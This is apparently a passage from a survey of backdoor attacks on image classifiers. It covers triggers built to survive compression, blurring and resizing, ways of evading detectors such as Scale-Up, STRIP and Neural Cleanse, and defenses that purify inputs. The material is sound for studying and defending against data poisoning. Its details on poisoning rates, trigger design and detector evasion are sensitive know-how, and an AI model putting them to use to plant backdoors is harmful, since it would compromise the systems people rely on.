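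Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, derive the effect for linear classifiers, which multiply each input value by a learned weight and add up the results. In their model, the attacker takes some training examples from one of two classes, adds the trigger α**v** to each and switches its label. Here **v** is the pattern, scaled to length 1, and α is its strength (not the opacity mask of the stamping formula, though it plays a similar role). Let h(α) be the weight that the trained classifier gives to the pattern. For a squared-error loss, and a pattern unrelated to the difference between the classes, they show that

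h(α) ≈ Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the training settings. When α is small, h grows in proportion to it. When α is large, h shrinks roughly as 1/α. The peak lies between, at α = √(B/C).

The decline happens because a classifier can learn a strong trigger with little weight. A weight of 0.1 on a trigger of strength 10 moves the classifier's score as far as a weight of 1 on a trigger of strength 1. Once the classifier gives the poisoned examples the attacker's label by a comfortable margin, more weight would not reduce the training error. If a trigger of strength 1 then arrives at test time, it moves the score of a classifier trained at strength 10 only a tenth as far as that of a classifier trained at strength 1.

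To test a deep, nonlinear network, Flynn and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes, with a 2×2 corner trigger on 5% of the training set. They held the test trigger's strength at 0.5 and averaged the results over 25 runs. As the training trigger got stronger, the ASR again rose to a peak and then fell, while clean accuracy kept rising. Lin and colleagues also found that weaker training triggers tended to reduce clean accuracy slightly more, though the loss stayed below 2 points.

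### Mixing faint and bold triggers

If bold triggers are easy to learn and faint ones carry over better, an attacker can put both in the training set. Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10's training images with the white square, using opacity 0.1 for half of the poisoned images and a higher opacity for the rest. They tested each network at ten opacities from 0.1 to 1.0 and recorded the lowest ASR, which they call the worst case.

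Lin and colleagues state in their abstract that mixing opacities of 1.0 and 0.1 raised the worst-case ASR from 10.61% to 92.77%. In their detailed results, however, that mixture reached 66.98%, and the 92.77% came from mixing 0.7 and 0.1. A later appendix fits the detailed results, describing the improvement as "at least 66.98%" and giving 92.77% only for extreme cases.

Even 66.98% is a large gain over training at a single opacity. When tested at opacity 0.1, a network trained only at that opacity had an ASR of 11.64%, and one trained only at 1.0 had 10.26%, so neither had learned to detect the faint square. Presumably the bold copies make the pattern easy to find, and the network can then learn from the faint copies to respond to a weaker version of it.

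Training on a mixture of opacities 1.0 and 0.1 gives an average ASR of 92.83%, about 2.4 points higher than the roughly 90.4% that Lin and colleagues' grid gives for training at 0.3 alone. They report a larger gain because they compare the mixture with a best single-opacity average of 84.67%, which covers only training opacities of 0.4 and above.

### A weaker trigger is also harder to detect

An attacker may deliberately weaken the trigger at test time. The Scale-Up detector multiplies an image's pixel values and flags the image if its predicted label stays the same. Lin and colleagues measured the detector's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, with 0.5 being chance.

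They trained a network with the opaque square. Lowering the opacity at test time from 1.0 to 0.7 reduced the ASR only from 99.65% to 91.62%, but Scale-Up's AUC dropped from 0.96 to 0.62. The AUC of STRIP, a detector that blends other images over the input and checks whether the label changes, fell from 0.99 to 0.80. Both detectors rely on a triggered image keeping its label when it is altered. A trigger that only just activates the backdoor is easier to disrupt, which probably explains why both AUCs fell.

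The attacker loses 8 points of attack success in exchange. The result suggests that if an operator's compression weakens the trigger before the detector examines the image, it may hurt the detector more than the attack. Lin and colleagues did not test that combination, but the possibility is a reason to run such detectors on the original file as well.

### From fading to blurring and compression

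Lin and colleagues cite preprocessing and compression among their reasons for studying mismatched triggers, but their experimental grids include neither. *Lilith* describes the work as limited to preset strength settings of the same trigger. Whether its results apply to blurred or compressed images depends on how closely blurring or compression resembles a change in one of those settings.

Blurring weakens some patterns exactly as lowering their opacity would. For example, it multiplies a single-pixel checkerboard by one number everywhere except near the image's edges. When the trigger is a 3×3 white square on black, a plain 3×3 average leaves its nine pixels at 60% of their original brightness on average, but it also softens the square's outline and spreads its light into the pixels around it. The MNIST grid doesn't include this blurred shape. If the network responded only to the nine pixels'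 average brightness, the grid would predict an ASR of 93.5% for a model trained on the opaque square (training opacity 1.0, test opacity 0.6), and the blur would do little harm.

JPEG compression doesn't simply weaken a trigger, since its rounding can erase one of the trigger's frequencies and enlarge another. Cropping and padding may move the trigger without weakening it. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) treats position as a separate factor from size and color. The enlarged flower on CelebA shows that a trigger can fail without being fainter.

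One experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closer to real preprocessing because it changes both the size and the opacity of a picture patch. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on a mixture of large opaque, large faint and small opaque patches, and compared it with a network trained only on large opaque ones. At full opacity, the mixture raised the ASR of a 4-pixel patch from 25.57% to 99.80%. For a patch that was both small and faint (5 pixels, opacity 0.4), the ASR rose only from 10.77% to 33.46%. Training on small patches and faint patches separately evidently doesn't prepare a network well for patches that are both.

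A direct test would blur or compress triggered images at several settings, measure the remaining contrast, and compare the ASR with the grid cell for the same contrast. Until someone does this, the grid is best used to predict the direction of the effect, not its size. If an operation mostly fades the trigger, a model trained on a faint trigger will tolerate it better than one trained on a bold trigger.

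### Stickers and plastic sheets

Lin and colleagues also tried physical triggers on networks they had trained with digital ones. For BadNets, they photographed stickers of different sizes from different distances, and for the blended attack, they used translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities. They report that the attacks worked when the physical trigger was larger or more opaque than the training trigger and failed when it was smaller or fainter.

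The paper shows example photographs but gives no success rates, stating only that physical attacks generally succeed less often than digital ones. This is consistent with the grids, but distance and lighting changed along with the trigger, so we can't tell from the photographs whether trigger strength was the cause.

### What defenders can do

Lin and colleagues advise defenders not to rely on a check at a single stage, because an attacker can adjust the trigger's strength to evade it. Spectral Signature, for example, searches the training set for images that look unusual inside the network. It found 98.60% of the poisoned images when the square had an opacity of 0.9, but only 12.80% when the attacker trained at 0.4 and tested at 1.0. The ASR in the second case was still 96.54%.

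However, an attacker who trains with a very faint trigger and can't check the finished model may end up with no backdoor. Training and testing at opacity 0.3 gave an ASR of 98.72% in the main CIFAR-10 grid, but only 11.75% in the networks used for another set of defense tests.

Faint training triggers can also be easier to find in the finished model. FeatureRE, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network, flagged networks trained at opacities up to 0.5 but missed the one trained at 1.0. Neural Cleanse gave the network trained at 1.0 an anomaly index of 29.8, far above the usual warning level of 2. In these tests, the training opacity that best evaded FeatureRE exposed the attack to Neural Cleanse, which is the main argument for using both.

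The combination remains untested. Lin and colleagues warn that checks at different stages can interfere with each other: if data cleaning removes only some of the poisoned images, the network may learn a weaker backdoor that later checks miss. They did adapt Neural Cleanse to search for a trigger that also works at reduced opacity. The adapted version reconstructed smaller patterns, as they had hoped, but it also found small patterns for non-target classes, so the real target stood out less. For the network trained at opacity 0.6, the anomaly index fell from 43.7 to 0.5, and the adapted defense would have passed a model that the original had caught.

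## Backdoors trained on compressed or filtered copies

Lin and colleagues made a network respond to faint triggers by training it on both faint and bold ones. An attacker who expects compression can similarly compress some triggered training images and train on both the compressed and uncompressed versions. Li, Zhai and colleagues had already done this in 2020 with random flips and shrinking. Two later attacks use compression and filtering.

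### Penalizing the difference that compression makes

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, start with a network trained on clean images. They put a trigger on some training images, give them the target label, and save copies of the triggered images as JPEG, JPEG 2000 and WebP files. For a triggered image x_b and its compressed copy x_bc, further training minimizes

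L = L₀(x_b) + L₀(x_bc) + α L_FC(x_b, x_bc)

L₀ is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network outputs the target label. L_FC is the feature consistency loss:

L_FC = λ₁ ‖E_m(x_b) − E_m(x_bc)‖ + λ₂ ‖E_{m−1}(x_b) − E_{m−1}(x_bc)‖

E_m(x) and E_{m−1}(x) are the lists of numbers, or features, that the network's last layer and the layer before it produce for image x. The double bars mean straight-line distance. The loss grows when compression changes these features, so training pushes the network to produce similar features for the compressed and intact copies. Xue and colleagues use the last layers because early layers react more to high frequencies, which compression alters most. They set α to 0.1.

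To use L_FC, the attacker must read the network's internal values during training and add a term to its loss function. The attacker therefore has to run the training, as in the outsourcing case that Gu and colleagues studied. A customer who read the training code might not be suspicious, because Wan and colleagues devised feature consistency training in 2020 to help ordinary classifiers handle JPEG images.

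It is unclear how much the extra term contributes. For ResNet-18, Xue and colleagues applied it only to the last fully connected layer, which outputs the class scores. The two L₀ terms already push both versions of an image toward the same label, and so toward similar scores. Xue and colleagues did not train a network on the compressed copies with α set to zero, so their results don't show whether the copies are enough by themselves.

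### Results for three triggers

They tested the method with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and with VGG-16 on 224×224-pixel photographs of 100 people from VGGFace. For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 intact triggered images and 3,000 compressed ones, together 8% of the training set. For the faces, they used 100 intact and 300 compressed, together 4%. The triggers were a pattern of Gaussian noise, a logo with the word "TEST", and a patch computed from a network as in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. They used quality 50 for JPEG and WebP compression. The table gives the ASR in percent on compressed test images, in the order JPEG / JPEG 2000 / WebP.

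| Dataset | Trigger | Ordinary attack | Trained on compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 6.63 / 6.20 / 3.97 | 98.77 / 97.69 / 98.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logo | 85.58 / 86.29 / 86.79 | 99.39 / 98.69 / 98.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Computed patch | 54.73 / 79.78 / 75.38 | 99.68 / 99.89 / 99.72 |
| Faces | Noise | 11.45 / 14.60 / 12.85 | 81.75 / 98.45 / 98.50 |
| Faces | Logo | 96.05 / 95.25 / 95.05 | 99.45 / 96.05 / 99.10 |
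| Faces | Computed patch | 96.55 / 96.40 / 96.30 | 99.70 / 99.65 / 99.65 |

Compression brings the common backdoor attack's success rate below 10% only for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10, although the abstract by Xue and colleagues states the result without that limit. The logo and patch triggers kept most of their success without any special training, and on faces such training could improve them very little.

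The method lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points compared with the ordinary attack using the same trigger. However, the CIFAR-10 networks had low accuracy even without an attack. The ResNet-18 reached 84.36%, while the same architecture reaches 93–95% in most of the other studies.

A few hundred compressed copies are enough. Xue and colleagues kept the 1,000 intact images with the noise trigger and varied the number of compressed ones. The ASR after JPEG compression was 74.98% with 300 copies and 95.02% with 600. The ordinary attack reached only 6.63% at a poisoning rate of 8%, so the difference came from the kind of poisoned image rather than the total number.

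The intact images may be just as important as the compressed ones. When Li, Chen and Chen compressed every training image, networks barely learned FTrojan's faint trigger. Xue and colleagues also trained their network on images with intact triggers, which could have taught it the pattern before it had to recognize damaged versions.

### Other qualities and unfamiliar codecs

Xue and colleagues then varied the JPEG quality at test time. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked almost as well as on uncompressed images at every quality above 30. On faces, the ASR stayed above 80% at qualities above 50, but the noise trigger did badly below that. That boundary is close to their default quality of 50. Similarly, the enhanced attack of 2020 survived ShrinkPad only up to the largest shrinking size used in its training.

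Xue and colleagues consider this a small shortcoming, because an attacker has no reason to compress an image so heavily. But an operator who re-encodes every upload can set the quality to 30. Their paper does not report clean accuracy on compressed images, so readers cannot tell how low an operator could set the quality before the classifier stopped being useful.

The robustness partly carried over to codecs that the attacker had not used. When the network was trained with the noise trigger and only JPEG copies, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 67.9% after JPEG 2000 and 72.4% after WebP. On faces it was 66.3% and 68.8%. These rates are far higher than the ordinary attack's. The Narcissus trigger that Li, Chen and Chen prepared for one codec failed with another, but they adjusted the trigger instead of the network, and a network trained to tolerate one kind of damage may well tolerate related kinds.

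### Trigger or compression traces?

The network may have produced these results by learning to treat compression itself as a trigger. Xue and colleagues compressed triggered images but not clean ones, so every image they compressed carried the target label. Yang and colleagues had shown that this pairing alone can plant a backdoor, with far fewer compressed images than the 3,000 that Xue and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Xue and colleagues themselves describe the network as learning the features of compression as part of the backdoor.

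If that happened, the network might label any JPEG "dog", with or without the trigger. The ASR on compressed images would be nearly 100% even if compression had erased the trigger. The transfer to other codecs would also be less impressive, because Yang and colleagues found that traces of one format can activate a backdoor trained on another.

The effect of quality is evidence against this explanation, at least for faces. Lower quality leaves stronger compression traces, so a network that relied on them should do better at low quality, but the noise trigger did worse. The face photographs had also been JPEGs before the experiment, which makes compression a less reliable sign of the target label. The question is open for CIFAR-10. Xue and colleagues could have answered it by counting how often the network labeled compressed, trigger-free images "dog", or by adding compressed clean images to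 the training set. Li, Zhai and colleagues had taken a similar precaution with ShrinkPad by adding clean images with its black borders to the training set.

### A trigger made of frequencies

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, choose their trigger by measuring which frequencies a clean network is most sensitive to. For each frequency, they add a faint wave pattern to a batch of images and count how many the network misclassifies. They then select the most sensitive frequencies, which for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 were 100 out of 1,024.

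The attack replaces the picture's own content at those frequencies with fixed values. For each color channel, it computes

x_p = F⁻¹( F(x) ⊗ (1 − M) + A )

where F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ its inverse. M is 1 at the selected frequencies and 0 elsewhere, and A holds the attacker's values, with a different value for each color. Because the original content is different in every picture, the change to the pixels is different too. What stays the same is the set of values at the selected frequencies.

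The change is very small, with a PSNR of 43.15 dB for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. The selected frequencies are probably mostly high, since Hammoud and Ghanem found that choosing frequencies at random, or choosing the least sensitive ones, brought in low frequencies and made the trigger easier to see.

### JPEG and an autoencoder as defenses

A trigger of this kind should be vulnerable to anything that discards fine detail, and Hammoud and Ghanem propose JPEG compression and autoencoders as defenses. An autoencoder is a network trained to re-create the image it receives, usually through a middle layer too small to hold everything, so it keeps the main shapes and colors and drops fine detail. The operator gives the classifier the re-created image instead of the original.

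With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each defense defeated both this trigger and FTrojan's, but neither defense removed the trigger of FIBA, an attack that changes low frequencies. The defenses also reduced clean accuracy, which fell from 94.38% to between 83% and 87% for the model with Hammoud and Ghanem's own backdoor.

They respond by having the attacker add processed copies to the training data. The table gives the ASR of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, in percent, with columns labeled by how the attacker processed the copies. The test images carried the trigger but went through no defense.

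| Poisoning rate (whole set) | Poisoned images | No copies | Autoencoder | JPEG | JPEG and autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.2% | 100 | 66.46 | 0.88 | 2.86 | 1.32 |
| 0.4% | 200 | 90.97 | 80.66 | 78.90 | 17.14 |
| 1.0% | 500 | 91.75 | 95.82 | 87.91 | 92.53 |
| 3.0% | 1,500 | 99.64 | 98.46 | 97.58 | 94.73 |

The 17.14% in the last column is the success rate on unprocessed images when the backdoor was trained for both defenses with 200 poisoned images. The table therefore shows how much this preparation weakens the backdoor on unprocessed images, not how well the backdoor survives the defenses. Hammoud and Ghanem show in a graph that the prepared attack survived JPEG compression, but they give no such result for the autoencoder.

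The autoencoder is also harder for an attacker to prepare for. Anyone can make JPEG copies with standard software, but each defender can train a different autoencoder, so the attacker would have to guess what it removes.

### The price in poisoned images

Without processed copies, 200 poisoned images were enough for an ASR of about 91% on ResNet-34. With copies for both defenses, the attacker needed 500 to reach about the same level. The trigger did not change, so no single image became easier to spot. In *Checkerboard*, by contrast, the attacker usually had to strengthen the trigger at test time as well.

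Using more poisoned images still raises the risk of detection if someone inspects the data, because they all have the wrong label and an inspector is more likely to come across one of 500 than one of 200. When the attacker runs the training, other people may never look at the images, so the added risk is close to zero.

The number of poisoned images needed depends on the network. WideResNet-34, a wider relative of ResNet-34, needed only 100 on CIFAR-10 to reach an ASR of 80.88% with copies for both defenses. VGG-19 stayed below 2% with 200 images and reached 86.15% with 500. But VGG-19 had hardly learned the trigger from 200 images without copies either, so most of the difference comes from the network. Hammoud and Ghanem suggest that VGG-19 loses a faint trigger from layer to layer, while the other networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged.

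Poisoning more images did not always make the attack stronger. On GTSRB, WideResNet-34 trained with JPEG copies had an ASR of 97.64% at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, but 43.81% at 1% and 78.19% at 3%. There is no obvious reason why more poisoned images would weaken an attack, so chance differences between training runs may be large here, and small gaps in the table above deserve little weight.

Hammoud and Ghanem's conclusion that the copies leave clean accuracy intact is not quite right on GTSRB. With copies for both defenses and a poisoning rate of 3%, WideResNet-34 had a clean accuracy of 89.46%, compared with 97.26% without copies. A customer who expected 97% might reject that model.

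### What each attacker has to control

Both attacks assume that the victim has outsourced training, but only Xue and colleagues' method requires the attacker to control it. Hammoud and Ghanem's attacker changes images and labels and then trains the network in the usual way, so someone who only supplies data could make the same changes.

That attacker would not need to know the victim's architecture. Hammoud and Ghanem poisoned ResNet-18 with triggers computed for three other networks, and the ASR was between 93.63% and 95.16% at a poisoning rate of 0.4%. They did not combine this test with processed copies, though.

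An attacker who supplies data may also lose the mixture of intact and damaged triggered images before it reaches the victim. If a website compresses all uploads, for example, only damaged ones get through. Li, Chen and Chen's attacker, who controls only the sender's encoder, faces the same risk.

### Old networks and newer defenses

The evidence for processed copies comes mainly from small images. Hammoud and Ghanem tested them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and GTSRB. They also attacked ImageNet, but without copies, so it is unknown how many more poisoned images the copies would require on full-size photographs. Even without copies, the ImageNet attack needed many poisoned images. Its ASR on ResNet-18 was 0.17% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 87.74% at 1%, which is roughly 12,800 images. Xue and colleagues used larger images, but only of 100 people's faces. Both papers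 tested copies only on convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2016, and neither includes a vision transformer.

Defenses newer than the simple autoencoder damage the image on purpose and then restore it with a large pretrained network, which should preserve more clean accuracy. Miah and Bi's method, Lite-BD, shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it with a network trained to sharpen small pictures. If the predicted label does not change, Lite-BD also removes one band of frequencies at a time. Miah and Bi compared it with ZIP, which blurs the image and restores it with a diffusion model (a network that builds a picture by removing noise step by step), and with SampDetox, which adds noise before restoring.

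Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 40.4% with ZIP, 29.4% with SampDetox and 7.2% with Lite-BD. Average clean accuracy was 87.9%, 77.9% and 88.2%, respectively. ZIP left the ASR of a visible 6×6 patch at 100%, and Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion model rebuilt the patch along with the rest of the picture. A restoring network can thus repair a trigger if enough of it survives the first step. Lite-BD lowered the ASR for this patch to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 54.4% on GTSRB.

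*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) addresses the loss of detail in such restorations. The method tags the picture with an image-tagging network, blurs it, and then restores it with a diffusion model guided by the tags. The tagging network works on the unblurred picture, so the trigger could affect the tags. In their example, a trigger on a photograph of a church added the tags "daylight" and "lead to", but not the attacker's target, "dog". Yu and colleagues report that the method reliably removes backdoors, and their tests include ResNet-34 on 256×256-pixel pictures and CLIP, a more modern network trained on images and text.

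Their five attacks include the 2020 attack trained on flipped and shrunken triggers. Neither they nor Miah and Bi test the attacks of Xue and colleagues or of Hammoud and Ghanem. An attacker's obvious next step is to train on copies that have been through the restoring network. This would be harder than training on JPEG copies, because Lite-BD's shrinking factor and a diffusion model's noise are random, so the same picture comes out differently each time. The label-consistent attack of 2020 already had too few poisoned images to cover ShrinkPad's sizes and positions, and a restoring network can produce far more variations than ShrinkPad.

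## Triggers designed to be both invisible and robust

An attacker who trains on damaged copies has to guess which operations will be applied to the trigger. The guess matters less if the trigger keeps its form under many operations, as a symmetrical trigger does under a flip. The attacks Poison Ink and Color Backdoor extend this idea to resizing, cropping and other operations, using changes meant to go unnoticed.

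### Color hidden along the edges

*Poison Ink* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds the trigger from each picture's own edges. The attack makes a line drawing of the picture with the Sobel operator, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. The lines differ from picture to picture, but the attack always colors them the same muted green.

A trigger made from an image's edges should survive flipping and resizing because the edges move with the picture. If a photograph of a truck is flipped, the edges of the flipped truck exactly match a flipped drawing of the original edges. After shrinking, they match only approximately, because the lines in the drawing also become thinner. Edges also run through most of the picture, so a crop usually leaves some of them.

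Green lines would be easy to see, so the attacker trains an "injection network" to hide the drawing. It takes a picture and the drawing and returns a picture that should look like the original. A second network is trained to recover the drawing from triggered pictures and return a blank for clean ones, while a third is trained to distinguish triggered pictures from clean ones. Between hiding and recovery, the training program randomly crops, resizes, flips and rotates the picture, so the injection network has to hide the drawing in a form that survives these changes. Afterwards the attacker keeps only the injection network and uses it to make poisoned images.

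Without the random changes, resizing cut the ASR from 99.95% to 43.73% on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of network to hide one fixed image in every picture instead of the line drawing, the ASR was only 13.42% before any preprocessing.

However, the injection network evidently spread much of the signal beyond the edges. In another test, Zhang and colleagues restored the original clean pixels along the edges of triggered pictures, and the ASR was still 66.39%.

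### Stealth scores

Zhang and colleagues measured stealth with PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and a human inspection test. LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts from two images, and a lower score means the images are more similar. In the inspection test, volunteers saw a clean picture beside its triggered version and chose the one they thought was clean. The fooling rate is the share of wrong choices, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results on 100 ImageNet classes. SPM adds a checkerboard-like pattern, and LSB hides data in the least significant bit of pixel values.

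| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 27.03 | 0.9921 | 0.0149 | 0 |
| Blended | 19.18 | 0.7921 | 0.2097 | 0 |
| SPM | 38.65 | 0.9665 | 0.0022 | 38.33 |
| LSB | 51.14 | 0.9975 | 0.0003 | 51.67 |
| Poison Ink | 41.62 | 0.9915 | 0.0020 | 53.33 |

On CIFAR-10, Poison Ink had a PSNR of 42.95 dB and a fooling rate of 46.67%. Zhang and colleagues report 1,500 answers per attack from 30 volunteers. However, all six nonzero fooling rates they give for the two datasets are whole multiples of 1/60, which would be very unlikely with 1,500 answers. If each rate is based on only 60 answers, its margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

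Fooling rates from different studies may not be on the same scale. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), participants looked for one poisoned image among five, so guessing would give a fooling rate of 80%. The attack scored nearly 80%. Poison Ink's 53% also amounts to guessing, so the attack was no harder to spot than Poison Ink.

### Poison Ink under resizing, rotation and cropping

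For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the victim's VGG-19 network on randomly transformed triggers, much as Li, Zhai and colleagues had done in 2020. But the attacker in *Poison Ink* supplies data and does not control training, so the results from training without these transformations are more relevant. The table shows CIFAR-10 ASRs, in percent, for both kinds of training.

| Dataset | Triggers in training | No operation | Flip | ShrinkPad | Rotation, 15° | Crop and resize |
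|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | Transformed | 98.48 | 98.62 | 98.20 | 96.10 | 96.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformed | 99.92 | 99.97 | 83.12 | 96.94 | 87.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | As supplied | 99.92 | 99.98 | 39.82 | 96.24 | 82.39 |

Poison Ink withstands flips, rotation and cropping in every setting tested, but ShrinkPad cuts its ASR on CIFAR-10 to 39.82% unless the training includes transformed triggers. The edges alone therefore do not make the attack robust to shrinking. Without transformed triggers in training, FTrojan's ASR under ShrinkPad falls to 9.99%, the floor for this dataset.

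With transformed triggers, however, FTrojan overtook Poison Ink, averaging 98.21% ASR over the five columns against 93.48%. Its PSNR, 41.10 dB, was almost as high as Poison Ink's. SIG, the sine-wave attack, averaged 99.43% ASR, but its trigger is easy to see.

The comparison may also underrate the simpler attacks. Under ShrinkPad, BadNets reached only 22.00% on CIFAR-10 even though it was trained on transformed triggers. Li and colleagues had measured 100% for BadNets after similar training. Zhang and colleagues may have used different or milder transformations.

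Poison Ink also needs a fairly large share of poisoned data. The default poisoning rate was 10% of the whole training set. Average ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 94.22% at a 3% rate but fell to 10.51% at 1%, where SIG still reached 98.79%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network needs more examples to learn a well-hidden trigger.

They did not test JPEG compression, which is a serious gap. They chose edges partly because edges are high-frequency content, which hides information well, but JPEG degrades that content the most, along with fine color detail such as thin green lines.

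### When the defense ruins the classifier

Zhang and colleagues also tried several harsher operations on test images, including a 3×3 Gaussian blur, which left an ASR of 90.36% on the ImageNet subset but only 40.60% on CIFAR-10. The same blur lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.92% to 52.53%, so the low ASR doesn't show that blurring defeats Poison Ink on small images. The blur removed much more detail from the CIFAR-10 images because three pixels are almost a tenth of their width, but little more than a hundredth of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet image.

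A low ASR means little when the network also misclassifies almost half of all clean images. The network may have missed the trigger for the same reason that it misclassified those images, and no operator would use a defense that reduces accuracy this much. Someone who needed to blur the inputs would retrain the network on blurred images, and the ASR of that network could be quite different.

A high ASR can also mislead, because a damaged classifier may mislabel images as the target class, as the age model in *Trembling triggers* did. Clean accuracy limits this effect. If accuracy on CIFAR-10 is A percent, the network mislabels 100 − A percent of clean images. Failed attacks in *Poison Ink* score about 10%, so Zhang and colleagues evidently counted images of the target class in the ASR, which adds another 10%. The network therefore assigns at most 110 − A percent of clean images to the target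 class. With 100 classes, the limit is 101 − A percent.

The table applies this limit to some of their results, in percent. Mixup here means blending the test image with a clean one, and RCA-SOC is a filter that strengthens object outlines.

| Dataset | Operation | Clean accuracy | ASR | Highest ASR possible without a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | Gaussian blur | 73.84 | 90.36 | 27.2 |
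| ImageNet subset | Mixup | 22.78 | 73.62 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 55.17 | 89.49 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 52.53 | 40.60 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | RCA-SOC | 11.47 | 77.75 | 98.5 |

The trigger clearly survived the blur on ImageNet and the noise on CIFAR-10, since errors alone could not produce such high ASRs. The other three results don't show whether it survived. Zhang and colleagues call the 77.75% ASR under RCA-SOC "acceptable", but a ten-class network with 11.47% accuracy is close to guessing, and it may favor the target class. Counting how many clean images the network assigned to the target after each operation would have distinguished the trigger's effect from such a bias.

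Another of their experiments is more useful because it varies the defense's strength. They located the edges in CIFAR-10 images and painted over them with a constant gray. When the edge detector used the same settings as the attack, clean accuracy was 60.98% and the ASR was 57.28%. A second setting gave 84.17% clean accuracy and an 88.25% ASR, and a third gave 90.49% and 97.89%. So an operator who can accept losing only 2 or 3 points of accuracy gains almost nothing from this defense.

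### One color shift for every pixel

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, use a trigger with no shape at all. They add the same three numbers to the color of every pixel:

p′ = p + t

Here p is the pixel's color as three components, such as red, green and blue, and t is the trigger. Flips, crops and rotations move pixels around, but the trigger does not depend on their position because every pixel carries the same shift.

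Resizing and blurring leave it alone for a related reason. Both replace pixels with weighted averages of their neighbors, and the weights w add up to 1, so

Σ w(p + t) = Σ wp + t

Averaging pixels preserves a uniform color shift, because the average shifts by the same amount as each pixel. JPEG also does little harm, because a uniform shift in brightness or color changes only the average of each 8×8 block. With the standard's example tables at quality 75, rounding can change that average by at most about half a level out of 255.

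These rules are close approximations. A pixel that is already pure white cannot become lighter, and ShrinkPad's black border lacks the shift. Jiang and colleagues report their main results in LUV, a color space designed around human vision. A uniform shift in LUV is slightly uneven in the red, green and blue values that most software averages.

### How much change the search allows

A large shift is easy for the network to learn but looks unnatural, so the attacker uses particle swarm optimization to search for a compromise. The search begins with 200 random shifts. For each one, the attacker briefly trains a stand-in network on poisoned data and measures the loss on the triggered images, where a low loss means the trigger is easy to learn. The attacker also penalizes shifts that make the triggered images differ too much from the originals. The candidates then move toward the best shifts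 found so far, for 20 rounds.

The search improves the ASR by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and about 13 on CIFAR-100, compared with random shifts. Its score includes no preprocessing, although Jiang and colleagues describe the search as guided by robustness. The robustness more likely comes from the shift being uniform.

*Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, the journal version of the work by Jiang, Li and colleagues, limits visible change by requiring a PSNR of at least 20 dB, an SSIM of at least 0.9 and an LPIPS of at most 0.02. These limits are loose. A PSNR of 20 dB allows a shift of 25.5 levels, a tenth of the full range, in all three color channels of every pixel. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet test, no volunteer mistook a picture with the BadNets patch for a clean one, yet the patch would satisfy all three limits if both groups computed LPIPS in the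 same way.

A uniform shift is less conspicuous than a patch because it resembles a change of lighting. Jiang and colleagues claim only that the images look natural to someone who has not seen the originals. They support this with example pictures, but ran no human inspection test and did not report the chosen triggers' scores. In a side-by-side test like Zhang and colleagues', many people would probably notice the shift.

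### Color Backdoor under preprocessing

Jiang and colleagues compared their attack with eight others on CIFAR-10, poisoning 5% of the whole training set. The table shows some of the ASRs in percent, with the clean accuracy of the Color Backdoor model in the last row. DeepSweep fine-tunes the network on transformed images and then transforms the test images. Refool adds a faint reflection, like one in a photo taken through glass, and Filter applies a photo filter.

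| Attack | No defense | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad-2 | JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.98 | 54.64 | 75.20 | 41.56 |
| WaNet | 96.14 | 45.66 | 57.13 | 13.05 |
| Refool | 92.47 | 86.37 | 93.51 | 44.57 |
| Filter | 99.14 | 85.56 | 92.57 | 23.16 |
| Color Backdoor | 97.55 | 87.64 | 93.61 | 96.89 |
| Clean accuracy, Color Backdoor | 89.77 | 85.50 | 86.15 | 81.78 |

Color Backdoor's advantage is almost entirely in surviving JPEG compression. Refool and Filter did about as well under DeepSweep and ShrinkPad, but both lost much of their ASR to JPEG. Clean accuracy stayed above 80%, so general misclassification could not explain Color Backdoor's high ASR. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) reports similar results on two more datasets, with a lowest ASR under these defenses of 81.52% on CIFAR-100 and 94.03% on GTSRB.

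Color changes are the obvious threat to a color trigger, whereas the black-and-white square of 2020 withstood them but failed when it moved. Jiang and colleagues randomly shifted the colors of test images in 50 trials. The ASR dropped sharply in some trials and stayed high in others, because this defense works only when the random shift happens to be in the opposite direction to the trigger.

They also varied hue and saturation by up to 30% during training, and the ASR of the LUV trigger fell only from 97.55% to 91.09%. However, this test did not vary brightness, which can be enough to form a trigger by itself. On the gray images of MNIST, a brightness shift alone gave an ASR of 99.31%. The journal version proposes a defense that turns images gray and has a network recolor them. Because this keeps the brightness of the image, it would not remove the brightness part of a trigger.

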